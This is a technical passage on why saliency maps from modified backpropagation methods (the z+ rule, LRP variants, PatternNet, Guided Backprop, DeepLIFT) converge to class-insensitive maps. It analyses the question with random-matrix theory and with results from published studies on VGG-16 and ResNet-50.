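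Replacing the standard normal entries of a single 512×512 matrix with their absolute values gives them a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The mean contributes a rank-1 matrix with a singular value of $512\times0.80\approx409$. The variation around the mean contributes singular values of at most about $2\sqrt{512}\times0.60\approx27$. The first singular value is therefore about 15 times the second after one layer. Each further layer multiplies this ratio by about 30, which corresponds to an exponent gap of $\ln 30\approx3.4$. The gap in the signed chain is about 3,500 times smaller.

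The figure of 0.016 is the long-run rate multiplied by sixteen, and it should not be read as the actual value of $\log(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)$ at layer sixteen. Haas and colleagues also work out the first correction for finite depth, a constant that adds to each $\log s_{i,L}$. Their main theorem and their appendix give this constant opposite signs. The appendix has it right, since the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and the average of $\frac1L\log s_{1,L}$ must therefore approach its limit from above. With that sign, the constants for the first two singular values of a wide ungated network differ by $\log2$, so at depths well beyond the width

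$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\approx2\,e^{L/2n}.$$

By this estimate, a 512-wide signed chain needs about 2,000 layers to reach the ratio of 15 that the matrix of absolute values has after one layer. At sixteen layers the chain is still far from this regime, and the usual spacing between the largest eigenvalues of wide random matrices suggests an actual ratio of around 1.1.

The rate stays this low only if the positive and negative entries balance. If the weights have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean again contributes a rank-1 part, which exceeds the random part once $\mu$ is larger than $\sigma/\sqrt n$. At width 512, that threshold is only 4.4% of the standard deviation. If the mean were 10% of the standard deviation, $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ would grow by a factor of about 2.3 per layer, and sixteen layers would be more than enough for convergence. Dadoun and colleagues prove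 that some departures from independent Gaussian weights do no harm, but their result for correlated weights requires the correlations to vanish quickly as the width grows. It also concerns only the largest singular value, so it doesn't bound the ratio to the second.

Singular values separate much faster in narrow networks. In *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks* (2014), Duvenaud and colleagues studied deep compositions of random functions. As they added layers, the composition responded to fewer and fewer directions in its input, and in the limit to only one. For the random functions they considered, the Jacobian is a product of independent Gaussian matrices, so the closed form above applies, with $n$ equal to the number of functions in each layer. With five functions, the exponents differ by 0.14 per layer, so sixteen layers multiply the ratio by about 9. To prevent this loss of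 directions, they proposed feeding the original input into every layer.

### Concentration without convergence

In the gradient, the first two singular values stay close together while most of the others become negligible. The participation ratio makes this easy to measure.

Suppose we send two random starting vectors $v$ and $w$, with independent standard normal entries, through a chain with singular values $\sigma_i$. In the chain's own principal directions, the dot product of the results is $\sum_i\sigma_i^2v_iw_i$. It averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}$. The squared length of each result is about $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$. The typical size of the cosine similarity is therefore

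$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}=\frac1{\sqrt{\text{participation ratio}}}.$$

To use this formula we need the average of $\sigma_i^2$, called $m_1$, and the average of $\sigma_i^4$, called $m_2$. The participation ratio is then $n\,m_1^2/m_2$. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated both averages with free probability, a branch of mathematics that describes the spectra of sums and products of large independent random matrices. For $L$ wide layers with Gaussian weights and a fraction $p$ of units switched on, their formulas give

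$$\frac{m_2}{m_1^2}=1+\frac Lp.$$

The participation ratio is $n/(1+L)$ without gates and $n/(1+2L)$ when gates turn half the units off. At $n=512$ and $L=16$, these ratios are 30 and 15.5, and the typical cosines are 0.18 and 0.25. Before the first layer, the typical cosine is 0.04. These cosines are calculated from the moments, not measured on a network.

*Genus expansion for non-linear random matrix ensembles with applications to neural networks* (2024) arrives at the same $1+2L$ by a different method. Its formulas for ReLU networks are $m_1=1/2^L$ and $m_2=(1+2L)/4^L$, so $m_2/m_1^2=1+2L$. The paper compares these predictions with averages over 200 simulated networks of width 500. In a separate simulation of two-layer networks with widths from 50 to 1,000, the results scattered less around the limit as the width increased.

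The same calculation works for layers of different widths, as long as all of them are wide. Each layer adds the reciprocal of its number of active units to the reciprocal of the participation ratio:

$$\frac1{\text{participation ratio}}=\frac1{n_{\text{start}}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1{p\,n_l}.$$

For the 512-wide network this is $1/512+16/256=33/512$, as before. Narrow layers therefore contribute most of the concentration. A 64-unit layer with half its units off adds 1/32, as much as eight 512-unit layers with half their units off.

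A cosine of 0.25 means an angle of about 75 degrees, so two such gradients still point in very different directions. The top direction doesn't dominate the chain either. Pennington and colleagues' formulas for the largest singular value imply that this direction accounts for about 9% of $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ without gates and 17% with half the units off. In a converged chain, it would account for the whole sum.

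Enough depth can still bring the plain gradient close to convergence. Pennington and colleagues trained networks of width $n = 400$ and depth $L = 200$, some of them with ReLUs and Gaussian weights. For these, $n/(1+2L)$ is about 1 before training. The formula isn't accurate here because it assumes that the width is much larger than the depth, but the gradients for different starting vectors must already be nearly parallel in such a network. It is therefore fair to say that the gradient does not converge in networks like VGG-16, but this is not true of all networks.

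Taking absolute values before drawing the maps, as Simonyan and colleagues did, can also make gradients look more alike than they are. Two unrelated maps with normally distributed values have a cosine similarity near 0, but this rises to $2/\pi\approx0.64$ when every value is made positive. If the signed maps have a cosine of 0.25, the absolute ones have a cosine of about 0.66. Dropping the sign therefore has a much larger effect than the sixteen layers do.

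### What the alignment figures measure

Haas and colleagues also prove that separated singular values keep the leading directions nearly unchanged. Suppose a matrix $A$ stretches the unit sphere into a very elongated ellipsoid, and we multiply $A$ on the right by a fixed matrix $B$. As long as $B$ doesn't cancel the leading directions, the long axes of the ellipsoid for $AB$ point almost the same way as those for $A$. The error between two axes is proportional to the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger.

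In the backward chain, $A$ stands for the layers near the input and $B$ for the layers near the output. The early layers determine which pixel patterns can dominate a gradient, and the deeper a layer is, the less it can change them. For non-negative matrices, the shrinking cone has the same effect much faster.

To test the alignment, the authors built ungated random chains of width 128 and compared the principal directions of the full product with those of half of it. They tabulated the absolute dot products between the two sets of directions, each ordered from largest singular value to smallest. They then computed the correlation between row number and column number, weighting each cell by its entry. This diagonal correlation is 1 if every direction of the full product matches the direction of the same rank in the half product, and 0 if all the entries are equal.

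| Layers in the product | Layers in the half | Diagonal correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.84 |

These numbers come from one table per depth, so they don't show how much the result varies between random draws. They are also a poor guide to the first two singular values, because the measure runs over all 128 directions and gives substantial credit for near misses. If direction 40 of the full product resembles direction 43 of the half product, that raises the correlation almost as much as an exact match. The score can therefore be high even though $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are close together. By the formula above, the 20-layer chain still has a participation ratio of about 6, and two random starting vectors would end with a typical cosine of 0.41.

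A better test of the exponents is how the individual singular values change with depth. In a network of 100 layers at width 128, at initialisation and with half the gates closed, the logarithms of the top 30 singular values changed roughly linearly with depth, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the theorem describes finite chains of the kind it covers, but this network is much deeper relative to its width than one with sixteen layers at width 512.

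### Orthogonal weights

The gradient doesn't concentrate at all in a deep linear network with orthogonal weights. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, and so does a product of orthogonal matrices. The network's Jacobian is such a product, so its singular values are all 1, and two starting vectors at right angles produce gradients at right angles, whatever the depth.

Researchers first became interested in this property because it speeds up training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli named it dynamical isometry, meaning that every singular value of the Jacobian stays close to 1. According to Pennington and colleagues' summary, Saxe and colleagues found that the number of passes through the data needed to train a deep linear network becomes independent of depth if the initial weights are orthogonal, but not if they are Gaussian.

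ReLUs break the isometry even if every weight matrix is orthogonal. Each mask removes about half of the directions, and the next matrix mixes the rest before the next mask again removes about half. The ratio $m_2/m_1^2$ is then $1+L(1-p)/p$, which equals $1+L$ for $p=1/2$, so an orthogonal ReLU network concentrates as much as an ungated Gaussian one. Pennington and colleagues conclude that no choice of scale for Gaussian or orthogonal weights gives a deep ReLU network dynamical isometry.

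Nonlinearities with an almost linear middle section can do better. The hard tanh function has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 outside. If the signals are small, nearly all units stay in the middle section, and $p$ can be as high as $1-1/L$. Then $m_2/m_1^2$ stays near 2 however many layers the network has, provided that the weights are orthogonal. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, extended this kind of result to a variety of nonlinearities, with spectra that remain concentrated around 1 even as the depth goes to infinity. ("Concentrated" here means that the singular values are all similar, which is the opposite of concentration in a few directions.)

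In the experiment with 200 layers, the most isometric tanh network learned several orders of magnitude faster than the least isometric ReLU network. For attribution, an isometric chain helps by keeping different starting vectors apart. That alone doesn't make the resulting gradients good explanations, because the chain preserves every difference at the output, including unimportant ones.

### Skip connections

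A residual block contributes a factor of $I+G$ to the chain of Jacobians, where $G$ is the Jacobian of the residual branch. If $G$ is small, the block changes every direction only slightly and the chain stays close to isometric. If $G$ is as large as the identity, most of this protection against convergence is lost.

*Spectrum concentration in deep residual learning* (2018) uses free probability to show that the spectrum stays under control in a very deep network only if the variance of the branch weights shrinks in proportion to $1/L$.

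The participation ratio gives the same answer. Suppose that $G$ is a random Gaussian matrix with entries of variance $s^2/n$. Each block then adds

$$\frac{2s^2+s^4}{(1+s^2)^2}$$

to $m_2/m_1^2$, compared with 1 for a plain Gaussian layer. At $s^2=1$ this is 0.75, which is hardly an improvement. With $s^2=1/L$ it is about $2/L$, so the total stays below 3 and the participation ratio stays above a third of the width, however many blocks the network has.

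The table applies the calculation to several untrained chains with $n=512$ and $L=16$.

| Chain | Participation ratio | Typical cosine of two random starting vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal weights, no gates | 512 | 0.04 |
| Residual blocks, $s^2=1/16$ | 181 | 0.07 |
| Residual blocks, $s^2=1$ | 39 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian weights, no gates | 30 | 0.18 |
| Orthogonal weights, half the units off | 30 | 0.18 |
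| Gaussian weights, half the units off | 15.5 | 0.25 |
| Absolute values of Gaussian weights | 1 | 1 |

The signed chains differ considerably from one another, but all are far from the last row. The residual rows leave out the gates inside each branch and the normalisation layers of real residual networks, so they show the effect of branch size but don't predict the figures for ResNet-50.

### Shattered gradients

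In 2017, Balduzzi and colleagues reported that in a deep network without skip connections, the gradients at different inputs become less correlated as layers are added, until they resemble white noise. They called this the shattered gradients problem. Skip connections slow the process considerably. This result seems to contradict the singular values, which suggest that gradients converge with depth.

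The two results involve different comparisons. Balduzzi and colleagues keep the output fixed and change the input, which switches units on and off and so changes the chain. Convergence concerns different starting vectors passed through the same chain, at a single input. If $C_x$ is the chain at input $x$, and $v$ and $w$ are starting vectors, shattering means that $C_xv$ and $C_{x'}v$ are unrelated, and convergence means that $C_xv$ and $C_xw$ are parallel.

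A network can have both problems. Suppose every chain has rank 1, $C_x=c_x\gamma_x^T$, and $c_x$ changes abruptly from one image to the next. Then all classes share the same map on each image, but the maps for two similar images have nothing in common. Sixt and colleagues note that their test resembles that of Balduzzi and colleagues, who used an effective rank to compare gradients across samples. But a high effective rank across samples is not evidence that the maps for different classes differ.

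Shattering also affects the methods that average gradients. SmoothGrad averages the chains of many noisy copies of an image. If each chain had rank 1 but both $c_x$ and $\gamma_x$ varied from copy to copy, the average would generally have a higher rank and regain some sensitivity to the starting vector. The average would still have rank 1 if either were the same for every copy.

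## Which attribution methods converge, and why?

Most modified backpropagation methods remove negative numbers, either from the matrices of the backward chain or from the signal that passes through them. The cone argument applies to rules that make the matrices non-negative. The other methods have to be considered separately, and for several of them the evidence for convergence is partly or wholly empirical.

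### The z+ rule

Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and the LRP variant α1β0 share one rule for their hidden layers. Unit $i$ contributes $w_{ji}h_i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above. The z+ rule discards the negative contributions to $j$, divides the positive ones by their total, and distributes the relevance of $j$ in those proportions:

$$r_{l-1}=Z_l^+\,r_l,\qquad (Z_l^+)_{ij}=\frac{[w_{ji}h_i]^+}{\sum_k[w_{jk}h_k]^+}.$$

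All entries are non-negative and each column sums to 1, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The rule needs no ReLU mask because an inactive unit has $h_i=0$ and receives no relevance.

In the first toy network, the hidden activations are 3, 1 and 0. Their contributions are 6, 1 and 0 to class A, and 3, −1 and 0 to class B. The rule drops the −1, and the two layers give

$$Z_1^+Z_2^+=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23&1&0\\\tfrac13&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac67&1\\\tfrac17&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac57&\tfrac23\\\tfrac27&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}.$$

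The backward pass starts from the class scores, 7 and 2, so the maps are $(5,2)$ for A and $(1.33,0.67)$ for B. Their cosine similarity is 0.997, compared with 0.16 for gradient times input. B's map is also misleading because it assigns two thirds of the score to a feature that doesn't affect B's output near this input. That feature raises B's score through the first hidden unit and lowers it by the same amount through the second, but the z+ rule keeps only the first path.

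Two layers are enough here because the columns of $Z_2^+$ overlap by 6/7, so the distance between the two maps is 1/7 of the distance between the columns of the two active hidden units. In a wide layer with random weights, two columns typically overlap by about 0.29. By the bound for columns that sum to 1, each such layer leaves at most 71% of the distance, so less than 1% remains after fifteen layers. Actual convergence is much faster because of averaging over hundreds of units.

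Sixt and colleagues conclude that Deep Taylor Decomposition necessarily converges. This holds if the columns keep overlapping by some minimum amount, a reasonable assumption for dense layers.

Pixels can be negative after normalisation, so Deep Taylor Decomposition uses different rules for the first layer. One of them, the $w^2$ rule, distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Another is for pixels that lie between known bounds $a_i$ and $b_i$, and distributes it in proportion to

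$$(x_i-a_i)\,w_{ji}^+ + (x_i-b_i)\,w_{ji}^- .$$

Here $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. Neither term can be negative, so the first layer cannot restore the chain's lost cancellations.

### LRP with negative contributions

The general form of LRP-αβ keeps the negative contributions but gives them a separate weight:

$$r_{l-1}=\left(\alpha Z_l^+-\beta Z_l^-\right)r_l,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

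The matrix $Z_l^-$ holds the sizes of the negative contributions, normalised like the positive ones. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the z+ rule. The common choice $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ lowers the cosine similarity in the toy network from 0.997 to 0.54.

This improvement doesn't last in deep, wide networks. In each column, the positive entries sum to $\alpha$ and the negative ones to $-\beta$, so there is always a surplus of 1. As in the simulated chains, a non-zero mean adds a rank-1 part to every matrix. For random weights and $n$ active units in the layer below, the mean entry is $1/n$ and the variance is about $(\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2)-1)/n^2$. Each layer then divides the gap between the cosine and 1 by roughly

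$$\frac{n}{\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2)-1}.$$

The chain converges if this number is above 1. That takes about 2 active units for α1β0, 15 for α2β1 and 128 for α5β4.

The estimate agrees fairly well with the simulated mixtures of positive and negative entries, which converged for $\beta$ below about 4. VGG-16's convolutional layers have 64 to 512 channels, a range that includes the threshold of 128. In trained networks, α2β1 still converged, while α5β4 converged less on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which has wider layers. Stronger negative terms can therefore prevent convergence, but Sixt and colleagues found that they also make the maps noisy.

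LRP-z does not separate the signs. It divides each contribution by the sum of all contributions to the same unit:

$$(Z_l)_{ij}=\frac{w_{ji}h_i}{\sum_k w_{jk}h_k}.$$

In a ReLU network, these denominators cancel along the chain. Write $z_l=W_lh_{l-1}$ for the values before the ReLU, with the biases absorbed into the weights. In matrix form,

$$Z_l=\mathrm{diag}(h_{l-1})\,W_l^T\,\mathrm{diag}(1/z_l).$$

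Between adjacent layers, $\mathrm{diag}(1/z_l)$ multiplies $\mathrm{diag}(h_l)$. The product is the ReLU mask $M_l$, with 1 for each active unit, where $h_l=z_l$, and 0 for each inactive unit. At the top, the last denominator cancels the class score that starts the pass. This leaves $x$ times the ordinary gradient, an equivalence that Ancona and colleagues proved, so LRP-z behaves like the gradient.

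The columns of LRP-z also sum to 1, so this property alone doesn't cause convergence. If a unit receives contributions of 100 and −99, its column has entries of 100 and −99 under LRP-z, but 2 and −1 under α2β1. Normalising positive and negative contributions separately limits the size of the negative entries, so the surplus of 1 dominates.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

The weights of a unit don't always show what the unit detects, because some of them may serve to cancel noise in the input. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) therefore proposes to learn a second vector for each unit, called its pattern, that estimates the direction of the signal. Sixt and colleagues write the pattern of unit $i$ as

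$$a_i=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w_i}{w_i^T\,\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w_i},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}[h]$ is the covariance matrix of the unit's inputs. PatternNet runs an ordinary gradient backward pass with these patterns in place of the weights, as *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes it.

Multiplying $w_i$ by the covariance matrix is one step of power iteration, so it turns every weight vector towards the same leading eigenvector. For example, suppose the covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The weight vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at right angles, but their patterns, $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.9,-0.1)$, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. In a trained VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the first singular value was more than 6 times the second for almost all the pattern matrices.

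A ratio of 6 in every layer would not be enough if each layer favoured an unrelated direction. A stretch by 6 and 1 followed by a stretch by 1 and 6 treats all directions equally. But there is a reason to expect the directions in PatternNet to match. Suppose one direction $e$ dominates the covariance of a layer's inputs. The pattern of unit $i$ is then approximately $e/(w_i^Te)$. If the layer is linear, its outputs vary mainly along a vector with entries $w_i^Te$. Sending this vector back through the patterns gives

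$$\sum_i (w_i^Te)\,\frac{e}{w_i^Te}=n\,e,$$

so every unit pushes the result towards $e$ and nothing cancels. This calculation ignores the ReLUs, and it is an argument for convergence rather than a proof.

Sixt and colleagues say that convergence may even be desirable in PatternNet, because its purpose is to recover the signal in the data. That is a fair defence of PatternNet as a way of visualising the signal, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

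PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the pattern:

$$r_{l-1}=(W_l\odot A_l)^T r_l .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the rows of $A_l$ are the patterns. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that this chain converges, because the known inequalities for such products were too weak. Instead, they cut the 3×3 kernels into 1×1 slices and compared singular values. The first singular value was considerably more dominant in $W\odot A$ than in $W$. They also measured how well the leading directions of neighbouring layers match. The match reduced the first singular value's dominance for plain weights but increased it in some layers for PatternAttribution. All these results come from a single set of patterns, as they acknowledge.

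One special case is easy to settle. If a layer's inputs are uncorrelated, with variances $\lambda_k$, the entries of $W\odot A$ are

$$\frac{\lambda_k w_{ik}^2}{\sum_m\lambda_m w_{im}^2}.$$

They are non-negative and sum to 1 for each unit, so the argument for the z+ rule applies. With equal variances, this is exactly the $w^2$ rule. Negative entries can appear only when inputs are correlated. Real activations are correlated, so the question remains open for trained networks. Still, the uncorrelated case makes the observed convergence less surprising.

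### Guided Backprop, Deconvolution and RectGrad

These three methods leave the weights alone and remove negative values from the backward signal. Written next to the gradient, the rules are:

| Method | Rule for one layer |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $r_{l-1}=W_l^TM_l\,r_l$ |
| Deconvolution | $r_{l-1}=W_l^T[r_l]^+$ |
| Guided Backprop | $r_{l-1}=W_l^TM_l[r_l]^+$ |
| RectGrad | $r_{l-1}=W_l^T(r_l\odot\mathbf 1[h_l\odot r_l>\tau])$ |

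RectGrad keeps a unit's signal only if the signal multiplied by the unit's activation exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Sixt and colleagues set $\tau$ so that 98% of the signal became zero.

Guided Backprop is non-linear because it applies a ReLU in the backward pass. In the toy network, it gives $(3,1)$ for class A and $(1,1)$ for class B. A linear method would give their sum, $(4,2)$, for the starting vector $(1,1)$, but Guided Backprop gives $(3,3)$, so no single matrix can describe its backward pass. The theorem on non-negative products doesn't apply either, because the network still has both positive and negative weights.

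The maps for different classes can still align. Removing the negative values from two unrelated signals leaves two vectors with only non-negative entries, which can't be more than 90 degrees apart and usually have a good deal in common. Suppose the weights are random with mean zero and the layers are wide. If two signals have a cosine similarity of $\rho$ before the backward ReLU, they have

$$\rho'=\frac1\pi\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)\right)$$

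after it, and the next weight matrix preserves this value on average. Starting from 0, the similarity rises to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three ReLUs. After fifteen, the number in VGG-16, it reaches 0.92. The forward mask $M_l$ hardly changes these figures, since it deletes the same half of the entries from both signals.

The backward ReLU aligns signals even when the weights are balanced, although the signals' similarity approaches 1 much more slowly than under the z+ rule. Sixt and colleagues measured similarities of at least 0.99 in trained networks, so random weights don't account for the full effect.

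### Why Guided Backprop redraws the image

The alignment of the signals doesn't explain why the maps look like the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, attributed this to partial image recovery. They began with a small random network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a dense output layer. In this network, the map for class $k$ is a sum over image patches $y$. Each patch receives

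$$\sum_i [V_{ik}]^+\,w_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i^Ty>0],$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th filter and $V_{ik}$ is the weight from that filter's output at this patch to class $k$.

The forward ReLU keeps only the filters whose dot product with the patch $y$ is positive. Averaged over many random filters, their components at right angles to $y$ cancel, while their components along $y$ are all positive and add up. The backward ReLU makes the coefficients $[V_{ik}]^+$ non-negative, so the components along $y$ still add up after weighting. The weighted sum is therefore approximately a multiple of $y$ for any class, and adding up these sums over all patches gives back the image.

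The average filter is proportional to $y/\|y\|$, so a low-contrast patch appears as strongly as a high-contrast one. The recovered image keeps the original's edges and textures but loses its local contrast.

The plain gradient has no backward ReLU, so in a random network $V_{ik}$ is positive as often as negative and the result is noise. Deconvolution also gives noise without max-pooling, because it ignores which filters the patch activated. Max-pooling largely replaces this missing forward mask by sending the signal back to the units that had the largest activation, which are usually active ones. Nie and colleagues confirmed this on a picture of a tabby cat, where deconvolution produced noise without pooling and a recognisable cat with it.

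The recovery needs small filters. Averaging works when there are many more filters than pixels in a patch, and for 3×3 patches with three colours, about a thousand filters bring the error below 0.1. A dense layer has to average over the whole image at once. In their experiment, a dense network with 70,000 hidden units produced worse pictures than a convolutional one with 64 filters, even on images shrunk to 64×64 pixels.

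The argument for trained networks is weaker. Nie and colleagues observed that the weights into two units of VGG-16's first dense layer had nearly the same histogram, and inferred that the modified gradients of all units in that layer are almost the same. But a histogram doesn't record which weight belongs to which input, so two vectors with the same histogram can be nearly orthogonal. The inference needs a reason why the order of the weights doesn't matter, such as the averaging argument that works for random networks.

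Their experiments support the conclusion better. For 10,000 ImageNet images, they compared the maps of two randomly chosen classes. The average distance between them was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backprop or Deconvolution, in VGG-16 with either random or trained weights. In another test, they altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the maps from the other two methods stayed almost the same.

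Guided Backprop returned every detail of the image when VGG-16 had random weights, but dropped much of the background when the network was trained. To find out which layers caused this, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a given layer and left the later layers random. Each group of trained convolutional layers filtered out more of the image, but training the dense layers made hardly any difference. Training therefore affects Guided Backprop mainly by changing which patterns pass through the convolutional layers.

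Zheng, Sang and Xu extended the recovery argument to RectGrad and the z+ rule in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025). They replaced the assumption that weights are Gaussian with the weaker assumption that the weight vectors favour no direction. As they predicted, the map aligned with the input about as well when weights were drawn uniformly from a ring as when they were Gaussian, and much less well when they were drawn uniformly from a cube.

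Under the z+ rule, each unit has its own normalisation factor, the ratio of its activation to the sum of its positive contributions. Their derivation instead treats the normalisation as one overall factor that disappears when the map is rescaled. In the toy network, the ratios for the two active hidden units are 1 and 1/2, and leaving them out changes the map for class A from $(5,2)$ to $(6,2)$. The proof therefore covers only a simplified rule, though its conclusion may well hold for the full one.

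Zheng and colleagues also present an experiment as evidence against the rank-1 explanation. They deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. In the dense layers they kept only 0.25% of the inputs. This leaves about 63 of the 25,088 inputs to VGG-16's first dense layer, so relevance can reach only a few parts of the last feature map. Convolutional chains converge locally before they converge globally, and one would expect this kind of loss from local convergence. The experiment does refute the stronger claim that no change to the upper layers can affect the map.

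### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the actual input with those on a reference input, such as a black or blurred image. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) requires the contributions to a unit to add up to the change in its activation between the two inputs.

At a ReLU, the method replaces the derivative by a slope over a finite step. If the value before the ReLU rises from −3 at the reference to 1 at the input, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1/4. The derivative would be 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls this the Rescale rule and adds separate scores for positive and negative changes. Sixt and colleagues give the rule for the positive scores in a linear layer as

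$$r_{l-1}^{+}=M_{>0}\odot\left((W_l^+)^T r_l^{+}+(W_l^-)^T r_l^{-}\right),$$

with an analogous rule for $r^-$. The mask $M_{>0}$ selects the units whose activation is higher than at the reference. $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative weights, so the second term carries scores from the negative stream into the positive one.

This mixing restores the cancellations. Under the Rescale rule, both streams pass through a ReLU with the same slope. If $r^+$ and $r^-$ both equal $m$ above a linear layer, the bracket is

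$$(W^+)^Tm+(W^-)^Tm=W^Tm,$$

which is ordinary backpropagation through the signed weights. This agrees with the result of Ancona and colleagues that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is a gradient with altered slopes, multiplied by the difference between the input and the reference. For a ReLU the slopes lie between 0 and 1. With a reference of zero and no biases, the method reduces to gradient times input.

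DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, allows the two streams to have different slopes. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that the rule measures how much the positive change adds to the output, once before and once after the negative change takes effect, and divides the average by the positive change. The streams no longer combine exactly into $W^Tm$, but the negative weights still connect them.

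Sixt and colleagues tested whether the mixing matters by removing it, using only $W^+$ for the positive stream and only $W^-$ for the negative one. The positive stream is then a chain of non-negative matrices, so it converges. The negative stream is a chain of non-positive matrices, and it also converges because the product of two such matrices is non-negative. In their tests, the modified method was among the fastest to converge, while the original did not converge.

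The toy network shows the same effect. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives $(6,1)$ for A and $(0,2)$ for B, and their cosine similarity is 0.16. Without the negative weights, the maps become $(6,2)$ and $(2,1)$, and the similarity rises to 0.99.

This is the clearest evidence that lost cancellations cause the convergence, because the two versions differ in little else. DeepLIFT can still converge in the same exceptional cases as the gradient.

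### Does Deep Taylor Decomposition justify its rules?

One argument for the z+ rule is a derivation from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slope there. Deep Taylor Decomposition applies the theorem one layer at a time. For each unit $j$, it chooses a nearby root point $\tilde a$ where the unit's relevance is zero, and attributes the relevance to the differences between the actual activations and the root point.

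To find the root point, one starts at the actual activations $a$ and moves along some direction $v_j$ until the unit switches off. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, show how the direction determines the rule:

$$r_{l-1}=\sum_j\frac{w_j\odot v_j}{w_j^Tv_j}\,r_{l,j}.$$

Moving along the weights, $v_j=w_j$, gives the $w^2$ rule. Moving only the inputs with positive weights towards zero gives the z+ rule. Moving all the inputs towards zero in proportion gives LRP-z, and setting $v_j$ to the unit's pattern gives PatternAttribution. The gamma rule lies between LRP-z and z+ and approaches z+ as its parameter $\gamma$ grows.

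The columns of these matrices always sum to 1, but the signs of their entries depend on $v_j$. No entry is negative if $v_j$ never has the opposite sign to $w_j$. The choice of direction therefore largely determines whether the method converges, and the theory gives no principled way to choose it.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that this freedom is a serious problem. If the root points stay fixed under small changes of the input, the decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point, plus the relevance at the root point, which is essentially gradient times input. If the root points may move with the input, the decomposition can produce any explanation.

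For a single unit with relevance $R(a)=w\,(a-\tilde a(a))$, the decomposition of the layer below uses the slope of $R$, $w\,(1-\tilde a'(a))$, which depends on how the root point $\tilde a(a)$ moves with $a$. If the root point is fixed, the slope is $w$. If it moves half as fast as $a$, the slope is $w/2$, and if it moves three times as fast, the slope is $-2w$. The theory doesn't restrict how the root point moves, as long as it stays in the region where the approximation is valid.

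A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, so a Taylor expansion is reliable only if its root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that applying the expansion layer by layer doesn't enlarge these regions. They also checked 1,000 inputs to a random network with three layers of ten units. For the gamma rule with $\gamma=1$, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which is necessary for lying in the same region. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root point and the input, so the difference between the two points can't explain the output. The network was tiny and untrained, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules can violate the theory's assumption about root points.

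They also examined a result that seemed to support the z+ rule. Arras, Osman and Samek had tested the rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and found that the rule's maps highlighted the object each question was about particularly well. They suggested that the convergence might matter only in very deep networks.

Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. The maps for a correct answer, such as "sphere", and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube", looked the same. When they asked a different question about the same picture, the map highlighted other regions. The network combines an encoding of the question with the image features before its later layers, so a new question changes the activations and therefore the matrices of the backward chain, whereas explaining a different answer changes only the starting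 vector. So a map can mark the correct object and still contain no information about why the network answered "sphere" and not "cube".

### What is proved for each method

"Observed" in the table refers to the tests by Sixt and colleagues on VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

| Method | Matrices in the chain | Proved | Observed or estimated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| z+ rule (Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop, LRP-α1β0) | Non-negative, columns sum to 1 | Converges if the columns keep overlapping | Rate in trained networks |
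| LRP-αβ with β > 0 | Both signs, positive surplus | – | α2β1 converges; α5β4 converges less on VGG-16 |
| LRP-z | Both signs | Equals gradient times input in ReLU networks | Does not converge |
| PatternNet | Both signs, rows turned towards one direction | Each pattern is one step of power iteration, up to scale | Converges |
| PatternAttribution | Both signs in general | Matrices are non-negative if a layer's inputs are uncorrelated | Converges |
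| Guided Backprop | Signed weights, ReLU on the signal | Approximate image recovery in random networks with many small filters | Converges |
| Deconvolution | Signed weights, ReLU on the signal, no forward mask | Noise in the same random networks without max-pooling | Converges |
| RectGrad | Signed weights, threshold on the signal | Approximate image recovery in random networks with one hidden layer | Converges |
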